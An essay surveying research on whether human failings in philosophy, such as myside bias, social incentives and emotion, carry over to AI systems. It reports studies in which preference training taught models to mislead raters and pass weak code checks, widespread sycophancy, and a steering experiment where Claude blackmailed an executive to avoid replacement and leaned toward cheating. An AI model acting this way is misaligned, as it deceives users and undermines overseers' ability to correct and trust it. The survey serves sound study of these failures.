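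The absence of a cause is the hardest of the four to establish. A model clearly has no salary, but to show that nothing else has the same effect on it, researchers have to study how developers train the model and how it behaves.

### What a disanalogy takes away

A calculation shows how much it helps to find that a human cause is absent. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose people fail at some philosophical task, and call the cause *general* if it would also operate in a very capable AI system. Given the human failure, let

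- the probability that its cause is general be 0.4;
- the probability that the AI system fails if the cause is general be 0.8;
- the probability that the AI system fails anyway, if the cause is not general, be 0.3.

The total probability that the system fails is then

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50.

Now suppose new evidence suggests that people fail at the task mainly because of something peculiar to people, such as fatigue. The probability of a general cause drops to 0.05, and the total becomes

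0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.04 + 0.285 = 0.325.

A relevant difference between people and an AI system removes evidence that the system will fail, but it isn't evidence that the system is competent. Here, the argument from human failure now provides very little evidence that the system will fail, yet the system still has almost a one-in-three chance of failing. Even if the probability of a general cause fell to zero, the total would only fall to 0.30, which is the chance of failing for other reasons, including substitute causes and machine-only errors.

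Evidence about the AI system itself could change the total much more. If researchers tested the system thoroughly and lowered the probability that it fails anyway from 0.3 to 0.05, the total would be below 0.09. If they found a strong substitute cause and raised that probability to 0.7, the total would be about 0.7, higher than before anyone discovered the disanalogy.

If people fail only because they get tired, then rested people would succeed, which suggests that the task isn't very hard for a good reasoner. This is some reason to lower the 0.3, but it relies on another extrapolation, from rested people to AI systems. Rested people might succeed because of something else that the AI system lacks, such as experience of the things they are reasoning about. Predicting AI success from human success therefore requires comparing causes, just as predicting AI failure from human failure does.

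### The narrow range of human ability

AI systems may eventually differ from people in ability far more than people differ from one another. Studies of people provide limited evidence about such large differences, because researchers often compare people of similar ability. Statisticians call the resulting distortion restriction of range.

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that reasoning ability has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of philosophical judgment in the whole population. Ability then accounts for 0.5², or 25 per cent, of the variance in judgment, and everything else accounts for 75 per cent. Next take a sample of people whose ability is only half as spread out, as measured by its standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so ability now contributes a quarter of what it did before, 0.0625 instead of 0.25. If the other influences vary as much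 as they did, the expected correlation in the sample is

√(0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.75)) ≈ 0.28.

Ability affects judgment exactly as it did before, but it now explains only about 8 per cent of the variance. The weaker correlation is also harder to detect. A study needs about 30 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level, but about 100 people for a correlation of 0.28.

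The studies that compared philosophers with other academics had larger samples, but nearly everyone in both groups had a doctorate, so the philosophers might have done no better than the others even if ability mattered a great deal. We can still learn something from these studies about philosophical training, because the two groups differed in it.

With good data on how much narrower the range of ability is in a sample than in the general population, researchers can reverse the same calculation to estimate the correlation among people in general. They can't use it to predict what happens beyond the human range, because it assumes a straight-line relationship and no human data show whether that relationship continues. Judgment might stop improving at some level of ability or improve suddenly at another, and this uncertainty applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic predictions about AI.

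A test score may also mean something different in an AI system. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a New Yorker and someone from Los Angeles with the same language skill could be very different ages, so they might respond differently to the treatment. Likewise, a person who solves very hard mathematics problems usually has other abilities that helped her learn to do so. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics might get the same score without those abilities to the same degree. If those abilities are what help people with philosophy, the score would predict less about the model than about the person.

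### Judging machines by human standards

Besides expecting AI systems to resemble people too much, researchers can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because it doesn't show that ability as a person would. Psychologists guard against this by separating *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the underlying ability. An anxious student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a student who cheats may pass without having learned it.

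Firestone's examples come from infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect things to fall, and they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

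Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines. Image classifiers had confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, where people saw only noise. But the classifiers had to pick a label from a fixed list, and people who were made to choose from such labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. So an error that looks peculiar to machines may partly come from the test.

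Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They discuss an earlier experiment in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example, a test of whether a model can keep track of a character's false belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format even though the probabilities it gives to different continuations show that it has the relevant ability.

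A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does first. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. They gave it a sentence with a missing word, about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ... were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The model learned nothing between the two answers, so the first was poor evidence of what it could do.

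Some differences remain when the test is fair. Firestone's example was a study in which nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The researchers suspected a basic limitation of networks that pass information in only one direction, without feedback connections. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later found that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections. A real difference between people and particular networks may therefore not hold for machines in general.

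A fair test can be hard to design in philosophy. Suppose researchers want to know whether the order of two trolley stories affects a model's answers. If they start a new conversation for each story, the model can't see the other one, so the test doesn't measure how well it resists order effects. If they put both stories in one conversation but ask for only a number in reply, the model may do worse than if it could reason first, just as people might.

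Comparing the model with an ideal person can also mislead. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's mistakes as lapses while expecting near-perfect accuracy from models. A model whose trolley judgments shift by ten percentage points is no worse in this respect than the philosophers, whose judgments shifted by about as much or more. But a society that plans to rely on AI systems for philosophy also needs to know whether they are good enough, and matching the philosophers wouldn't settle that.

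Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for the assumption that a system which solves a problem differently from people doesn't really have the ability. For example, a model can add if it has learned a general method that works on new sums, even if people use a different method. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would lack this ability, because it couldn't work out a sum that wasn't in the table. One objection is that human thought is the natural yardstick, since models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers may start by looking for human abilities but shouldn't require human methods.

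This is convincing for addition, where anyone can check the sums. Without an answer key, readers judge a philosophical answer partly by the reasoning behind it, so they would find an answer harder to assess if a system reached it by unfamiliar reasoning. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the reasoning defective. Researchers could still test the system for order effects, framing effects and inconsistency. A system that passed these tests would have done better on them than many philosophers, even if it reasoned very strangely.

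## Social incentives in people, approval in training

Philosophers' careers depend on journal referees and hiring committees, who have no known answers to check a position against and so can reward it only for how it seems to them. A clever defence of a fashionable view may therefore help a career more than a plain argument for an unfashionable view that is true. People also take sides out of loyalty to a teacher or political group, and keep quiet about conclusions that would make them look odd.

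Social incentives can't explain every human failure in philosophy. Some philosophers' judgments about trolley cases shifted with the order of the cases, even though their answers to the questionnaires could hardly have affected their careers. Social incentives better explain what people do over years, such as sticking to a position they have defended in print.

Dai thinks the problem is more basic than career incentives. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that morality is in large part a "status game", in which people espouse values partly to gain standing. In his view, people leave this out of discussions of ethics because admitting it lowers their standing, and he suspects that no technical or philosophical advance will change that. He offers no way of measuring status, and if people's silence counts as evidence for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against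 it. But the comparison with AI needs only the weaker claim that people who can't check an argument's conclusion will sometimes reward the wrong argument, whatever their motives.

### Reasoning for an audience

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved for use on other people, and that its main function is to produce and evaluate arguments. By reasoning they mean reaching a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it. Their proposal differs from the usual view, which is that reasoning helps a person correct her own mistakes.

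On Mercier and Sperber's account, listeners gain from what others tell them, but speakers may mislead them, so listeners check who is speaking and whether the claim fits what they already believe. These checks sometimes block true claims. A speaker can get past them by showing that the listener's own beliefs support the claim, so she needs reasons for her side. Reasoning that evolved to find such reasons should favour what the reasoner already thinks, which would account for the myside bias. Mercier and Sperber also cite evidence that people who fail logical puzzles alone do much better when the same puzzles come up in an argument. Skilled arguers, they write, are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". This would help explain why more intelligent people show about as much of the bias as others.

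The main objection, from Dogramaci's *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), is that the bias doesn't seem to benefit the speaker. Manipulating a listener would benefit her, but the myside bias only helps her spread what she already believes, true or false. Suppose two people disagree about tomorrow's weather on the same evidence. Either could be wrong, so neither gains by converting the other. If one knows she has extra evidence, she can present it without any bias.

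Mercier and Sperber answer that people can share the work of reasoning. Two engineers choosing a design for a bridge can each argue for one design and then compare arguments, so that each has to find only half of them. Dogramaci replies that this case is unusual, because the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and when people miss them, the bias is usually to blame. He allows that dividing the work might help in mathematics, where proofs are long. It might help in philosophy for the same reason, but philosophy is too recent to explain how reasoning evolved.

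Other critics accept more of the theory. In commentaries printed with the original article, Jean-Louis Dessalles proposed that people argue to show off their skill at catching lies and errors. Jonathan Evans replied that an ability that evolved for arguing can still be used for thinking ahead. Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, found the evolutionary case persuasive but doubted the accompanying account of the mind. The bias is much better established than any of these explanations.

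### From careers to ratings

A language model has no job to lose and no colleagues whose respect it needs, so it can defend an unpopular thesis and then attack it without risk to itself.

But preference training rewards a model for approval more directly than any university rewards a philosopher, which makes it a plausible substitute cause. The training usually works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
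2. Raters choose the answer they prefer.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).
4. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An automatic procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

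The truth of an answer affects the score only so far as raters notice it and care about it.

A small preference among raters can become a large one in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. By the formula in step 3, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training runs until it reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to

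(its probability before training) × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say that the model originally gave the two answers equally often. With β = 1, it ends up giving the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time, just as the raters would choose it. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the agreeable answer 98 per cent of the time. Real training is messier and developers combine several rewards, but the calculation shows how a substitute cause could produce a stronger effect than the human failing it came from.

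Reward models do tend to favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggests an answer. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models switched to the user's wrong suggestion on between 22 and 55 per cent of the questions where they had favoured the right answer. A model trained on such scores would learn that agreeing with a mistaken user often raises its score.

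### Convincing without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They used two small language models, which are now old. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could check whether raters' judgments were correct.

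For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model. The reward for one was modeled on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the reward for the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. The researchers had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, having found that people also mostly checked programs with simple tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

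| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Although nobody had told either model to mislead anyone, the reading model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent arguments that contained subtle causal fallacies. The programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the raters' own tests but were still partly wrong.

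Raters had only three minutes to read a long passage, and would presumably have caught more errors with more time. Wen and colleagues took their answer key for the reading questions from people who had no time limit. But unlimited time doesn't produce an answer key in philosophy, where experts still disagree after decades of work on a question. The fallacious arguments in the study are also easier to imagine in an essay on free will than in a computer program, because a program has to run.

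Newer models are much more persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. When an AI system convinces someone of a claim, she should therefore give less weight to the fact that she found it convincing. The result doesn't show that the systems argue for falsehoods, or that preference training made them persuasive. Dai fears that such systems could slow philosophy down in absolute terms if they are better at making ideas sound plausible than at making progress.

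### Agreement with the user

The failure researchers have measured most often is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Myside bias usually leads a person in an argument to defend her own view, whereas sycophancy leads a model to defend the user's. This may be worse for someone thinking a question through, because Mercier and Sperber expect biased arguers to correct each other in discussion, while a sycophantic model gives the user more support for the view she already holds.

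*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask AI systems for everyday advice. The preprint (Cheng, 2025) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Two experiments with 1,604 participants then examined how such advice affects the people who receive it.

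One test asks a model about a moral conflict from both sides. In its review of earlier work, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of cases. This is partly excusable because the models heard only one party's account at a time, though a careful adviser could ask what the other party would say. A model that affirms both sides contradicts itself, so an observer can count this as a failure without deciding who was right.

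Sycophancy also seems to be most common where answers are hardest to check. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found it in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. These are a developer's figures about its own product. The higher rates may also not be due to the difficulty of checking answers, since users may bring more fixed opinions to these topics.

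Whether newer models are less sycophantic depends on the test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in early evaluations, larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones. But *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that when users kept up the pressure over several turns, larger models held their positions better, and models trained to reason at length did better still. In that paper's debates, OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed sides.

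Other measures show little progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, and it found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy scores were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 (higher means more sycophantic). The rise in the middle generation was small but too large to be chance, and the latest generation was no better than the first. Capability seems to help a model hold a position under pressure, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from taking the user's side in the first place.

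These tests may also miss subtler flattery. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that a model can flatter people by disagreeing with them. An eminent mathematician might enjoy pushback that treats him as an equal. Philosophers seem especially susceptible to this because they pride themselves on welcoming objections. A model that flattered them this way would score well on a benchmark that counts agreement as sycophancy.

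### How much preference training is to blame

Preference training can produce sycophancy, but it may not be the main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training, using tests of factual answers, opinions and moral dilemmas. It traced most of the sycophancy to pretraining and the next stage, in which developers train the model on example conversations, and found that preference training played a secondary role.

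Earlier results conflict. Some researchers found sycophancy in base models, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that an attempt to repeat this on OpenAI's base models failed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, base models usually resisted pressure to endorse unethical views better than their assistant versions did, but neither kind was consistently better when a question contained a false assumption. The assistant versions had gone through several kinds of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

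If sycophancy comes mostly from the earlier stages of training, models partly copy it from people, who often agree with each other out of politeness. The finding about people would then apply to AI more directly than it would through raters' preferences alone, and better raters would remove less of the problem. This possibility affects Wen and colleagues' result less, because they compared the same models before and after optimising them for approval.

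### Contested questions and strange conclusions

Developers also decide how a model should handle questions that bitterly divide people. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several models from 2024 with earlier ones and found that the newer models agreed with users much less often and took neutral stances much more often. Their stances also depended on the language of the conversation, particularly on subjects such as atheism and abortion. This dependence on language resembles a framing effect.

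A company has good reasons to want neutral answers, since it serves people who disagree and probably shouldn't use its product to campaign on abortion. But neutrality isn't a sign of philosophical competence, because a model could take a neutral stance on every hard question without understanding any of them. Unlike the model, the developer has a reputation to protect, and training can pass the developer's caution on to the model. Developers may also differ from one another in what they want. Dai asked what Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tells Musk himself about philosophy, and worried that AI systems could give very different answers to different people.

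Raters may also reject moral conclusions that are strange but correct. An episode of Forethought's podcast with Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether selecting against answers that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Many moral views that are now ordinary, such as the view that slavery is wrong everywhere, once seemed odd or dangerous to most respectable people.

Raters can do this damage even if they are nearly always right. Suppose that 10 out of 100 strange moral conclusions are correct. A rater who rejects all 100 is right 90 times, which looks like good judgment. But a model trained on her ratings learns to avoid all 10 correct conclusions, which are the ones people could have learned the most from.

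Popularity with ordinary readers doesn't show that advice is good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The model's advice may have been better, but OpenAI had trained it to write answers that people rate highly, so it would probably have scored well even if its advice was no better than Appiah's.

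Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. He thinks this can work because people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Graders could then train a system somewhat better than themselves, which would help to grade the next one. He accepts that some conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, are wrong enough to count against the reasoning. That exception is sensible, but a grader will also apply it to moral conclusions she finds absurd, so her grades will still depend partly on whether she agrees. The research on myside bias also suggests that she will look harder for flaws in an argument she dislikes.

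### Changing the reward

Developers who find that a reward has taught a model to flatter can replace that reward, but nobody can redesign human status competition. Universities offer secure jobs and journals hide authors' names from referees, yet philosophers still care what their colleagues think of them.

In 2025, an update made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that was "holding sycophancy in check". Changing the rewards can therefore increase sycophancy quickly, and a well-chosen reward can restrain it.

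Removing sycophancy without causing other faults is harder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations in which supporting the user would be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserved support. Instructing the models to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them withhold deserved support more often.

Models can also become too resistant to changing their answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The two rates had a correlation of 0.90 among models with public weights, so the less sycophantic models also tended to be less likely to change their answers for a good reason. *One Bias After Another* found a similar trade-off after removing the internal signal for agreement from one reward model. On one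 set of questions, wrong suggestions misled the model 16 per cent of the time, down from 36.5, but correct suggestions helped it only 16.8 per cent of the time, down from 57.

Where answers can be checked, developers could reward a model for changing its mind only when the new answer is right. In philosophy, they would first have to know which objections deserve a change of mind, and users can't easily tell them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more than others and thought them less biased. A company that relies on its users' opinions could therefore make its product worse while its ratings improve. Developers can redesign the reward, but a company that stops relying on users' opinions may lose users to one that still does.

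Still, AI training differs from the human case because developers can change the reward, so the persistence of status-seeking among people is a poor guide to how long sycophancy will last in AI systems. Developers can correct some sycophancy without knowing the right answer. For example, they can penalise a model for siding with both parties to the same quarrel, whichever of them was right. It is much harder to tell whether a model has dropped a strange moral conclusion because the argument for it was bad or because raters disliked it.

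## Emotion and motivated reasoning

A philosopher may judge badly because of how she feels, even when she has no audience to please. She may find an act so repellent that she never considers the case for it, or she may want a conclusion to be true and reason her way towards it. A language model has no body with which to feel disgust and no obvious stake in any conclusion, so AI systems would seem to escape both of these causes of human failure.

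### How emotion affects moral judgment

The best-known account of how emotion affects moral judgment is psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene thinks people have quick emotional reactions to some acts and a slower ability to weigh consequences. Pushing someone to his death, as in Push, sets off such a strong reaction that most people condemn it. Diverting the boxcar in Switch sets off a weaker one, so most people compare the number of deaths and approve. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that dilemmas like Push produced more activity in areas linked to emotion than dilemmas like Switch.

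Greene infers that people should trust these reactions less in unfamiliar cases, partly because the reactions respond to details such as physical contact, which hardly anyone would defend as morally important. The philosopher Selim Berker replied that the brain scans add almost nothing to this argument. The argument depends on the claim that physical contact doesn't matter morally, which is itself a moral judgment.

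Brain scans also can't show whether the emotion causes the judgment. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs et al., 2007) studied six people with damage to a brain area needed for normal guilt and compassion. In difficult dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding, these patients endorsed the harmful act more often than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Their answers to less emotional dilemmas were normal. This is better evidence of a cause, but it comes from only six patients, and they were not simply less emotional. In another experiment, patients with this kind of damage were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of some money and get nothing, which looks more like anger than calculation.

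Other psychologists claimed that even *incidental* emotion, which has nothing to do with the question, affects moral judgment. In their experiments, people judged others more harshly after smelling something foul or drinking something bitter. Later studies have given these claims little support. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments on incidental disgust and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eleven labs later repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people (the original had 57) and found little or no effect. The evidence that order and wording affect moral judgment is much stronger.

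### What a lack of feeling might cost

Some philosophers think that people learn about value through their feelings, roughly as they learn about colour through sight. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels for Jim and can't do it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story to argue that people should sometimes check their principles against their sympathies. Someone with Huck's principles but no sympathy would have turned Jim in, which would have been consistent but terrible.

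On this view, the patients in the lesion study may have lost a source of evidence rather than a source of error. The study can't show which they lost, because nobody can check which answers to the dilemmas are correct.

An AI system that can't feel pleasure or pain might lack this evidence too, though Bentham's Bulldog expects it to get much of it second-hand from human text. People born unable to feel pain provide a partial test of how far such second-hand knowledge goes. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, found that twelve such people, when given verbal descriptions of injuries, had normal knowledge of which ones hurt. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody cried out or grimaced, they rated the pain lower than other people did.

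This suggests that second-hand knowledge works well in cases that people have already described, and less well when someone has to notice pain without being told about it. Whether a new kind of mind can suffer is one of these harder cases. The comparison is imperfect because these people could reason from other unpleasant feelings, and a language model may have none.

### Moods in the prompt

If a model has no moods, an unpleasant but irrelevant story shouldn't change its answer to a moral question. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 short stories and 30 images that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. For example, a pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a bad smell. The paper left out anything upsetting enough to excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

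In one experiment, researchers gave a model a story, followed by the word "Later" and a moral choice. Some choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. In others, both options broke a common moral rule. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the option that followed a given rule.

The largest change was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. On easy choices, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral option by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so much of the drop came from putting any story in the prompt. The effect of the emotion itself, measured as the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories, was at most a little over 10 points on these choices. In judgments of other people's behaviour, the largest such difference was over 15 points, in the small model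 Qwen3-4B. Images had effects of one or two points at most.

The stories had less effect on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 and the only large model in the study. They mostly had no significant effect on how it judged other people, although unpleasant ones still made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral option for itself. All the models tested are well behind current ones, and the study shows no clear trend with size.

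Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made some worse. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One possible reason appears in the written reasoning, where Qwen3-4B, after a story about a dirty roommate, considered that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and took this into account when predicting what the user would do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training data often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour.

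If that is right, a model can show the effects of a mood without having one, because it has learned from stories how moods change what people do. This learned pattern would take the place of mood as the cause, and its effect could be larger than that of mood in humans. Incidental disgust barely affects people in the best replications, but the small models were susceptible to such influences, so the human results would not have predicted how these models behave.

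### Emotion-like states inside a model

An unpleasant story might also change something inside the model that works like a mood. Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the components of language models that produce emotional language. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) then examined how such components affect the behavior of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

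The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They got a pattern for each emotion by averaging the activity over all the stories about it and subtracting the average over all emotions. To check that the patterns responded to meaning, they gave the model messages that differed only in how much of a painkiller the user claimed to have taken. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

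The researchers then added patterns artificially, a method they call steering. They scored 64 activities by how often the model preferred each one to the others. Scores ranged from about 580 for helping to defraud elderly people to about 2,460 for being trusted with something important to someone. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

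Steering also changed what the model did. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds that moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage.

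These tests involved conduct rather than philosophy, and researchers induced the states by steering the model. But the "desperate" pattern also rose without steering when the model repeatedly failed at a programming task, and it peaked as the model considered cheating. Something similar might happen when a model repeatedly fails to answer an objection, though researchers would need to test that separately.

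The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross deny that these patterns amount to emotions. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts through an episode, but they think the model has only learned the concept of fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the related objection that a pattern for fear may represent the fear of a user or a fictional character rather than the model's own. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a model would use its concept of fear to predict text either way. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that the patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the current passage, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

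Whether a model feels desperate matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but not for predicting its errors. If two systems cheat more often whenever the same pattern is strong, a developer should expect the same mistakes from both, even if only one feels something. The objection about attention is more relevant to prediction. A frightened person may overlook an argument because fear has narrowed her attention, and a model without that mechanism wouldn't make the mistake for that reason.

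### Politics and numbers

The evidence on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion that the reasoner has a non-evidential reason to reach, comes mostly from politics. Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. In one version, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
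|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, participants judged from a table of results whether a skin cream helped a rash. More people improved with the cream than without it, but many more people used it. The rash improved in 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream apparently did harm. Numerate participants were better at seeing this. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun-control law on crime. In this version, numerate people did much better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but hardly any better when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, checking the numbers more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

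Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment on five political issues with a large representative sample of Americans and did not replicate the finding about ability. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people did better whether it suited them or not. This agrees with the earlier finding that intelligence has little relation to how much people favour their own side.

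A model has no political party, but a user can tell it to answer as someone who does. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned personas to eight models and gave them a version of Kahan's gun-control test. Models with a political persona were up to 90 per cent more likely to read the data correctly when the right answer suited the persona. Prompts designed to reduce the bias mostly failed. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that partisan personas made models differ more in which political messages they endorsed, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques.

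Models that aren't given a persona mostly don't show the human pattern. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models. One of the original studies made party loyalty more salient by telling people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. The models' answers did not reliably change between conditions as people's had. The highest correlation with the human results in any study was 0.53, and most were much lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few usable answers to be scored on any of the four studies.

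This finding doesn't show that the models were impartial, since a model whose answers vary differently from people's may still be biased in some other way. But it suggests that party loyalty doesn't affect a model's answers until someone gives it a persona. Even then, a model playing a partisan may not be making a mistake, since partisans do misread such tables and the user asked for a partisan. The danger is that a user may ask a model to defend a theory, such as utilitarianism, and then rely on it to assess the evidence fairly.

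### Believing one's own essay

People may also come to believe what they have argued for. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, someone who freely writes an essay against her own view feels uncomfortable about the mismatch and reduces the discomfort by changing her view. If she had no choice about writing it, she can blame whoever gave the order, so her view should change less.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin would change how OpenAI's GPT-4o rated him as a leader. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rated him. The researchers instructed it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved towards the view it had argued for, and they moved further when the researchers had told it that it could choose which essay to write. After a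 favourable essay, its ratings rose by 2.0 standard deviations without the choice and 2.7 with it. These effects are very large by the standards of psychology.

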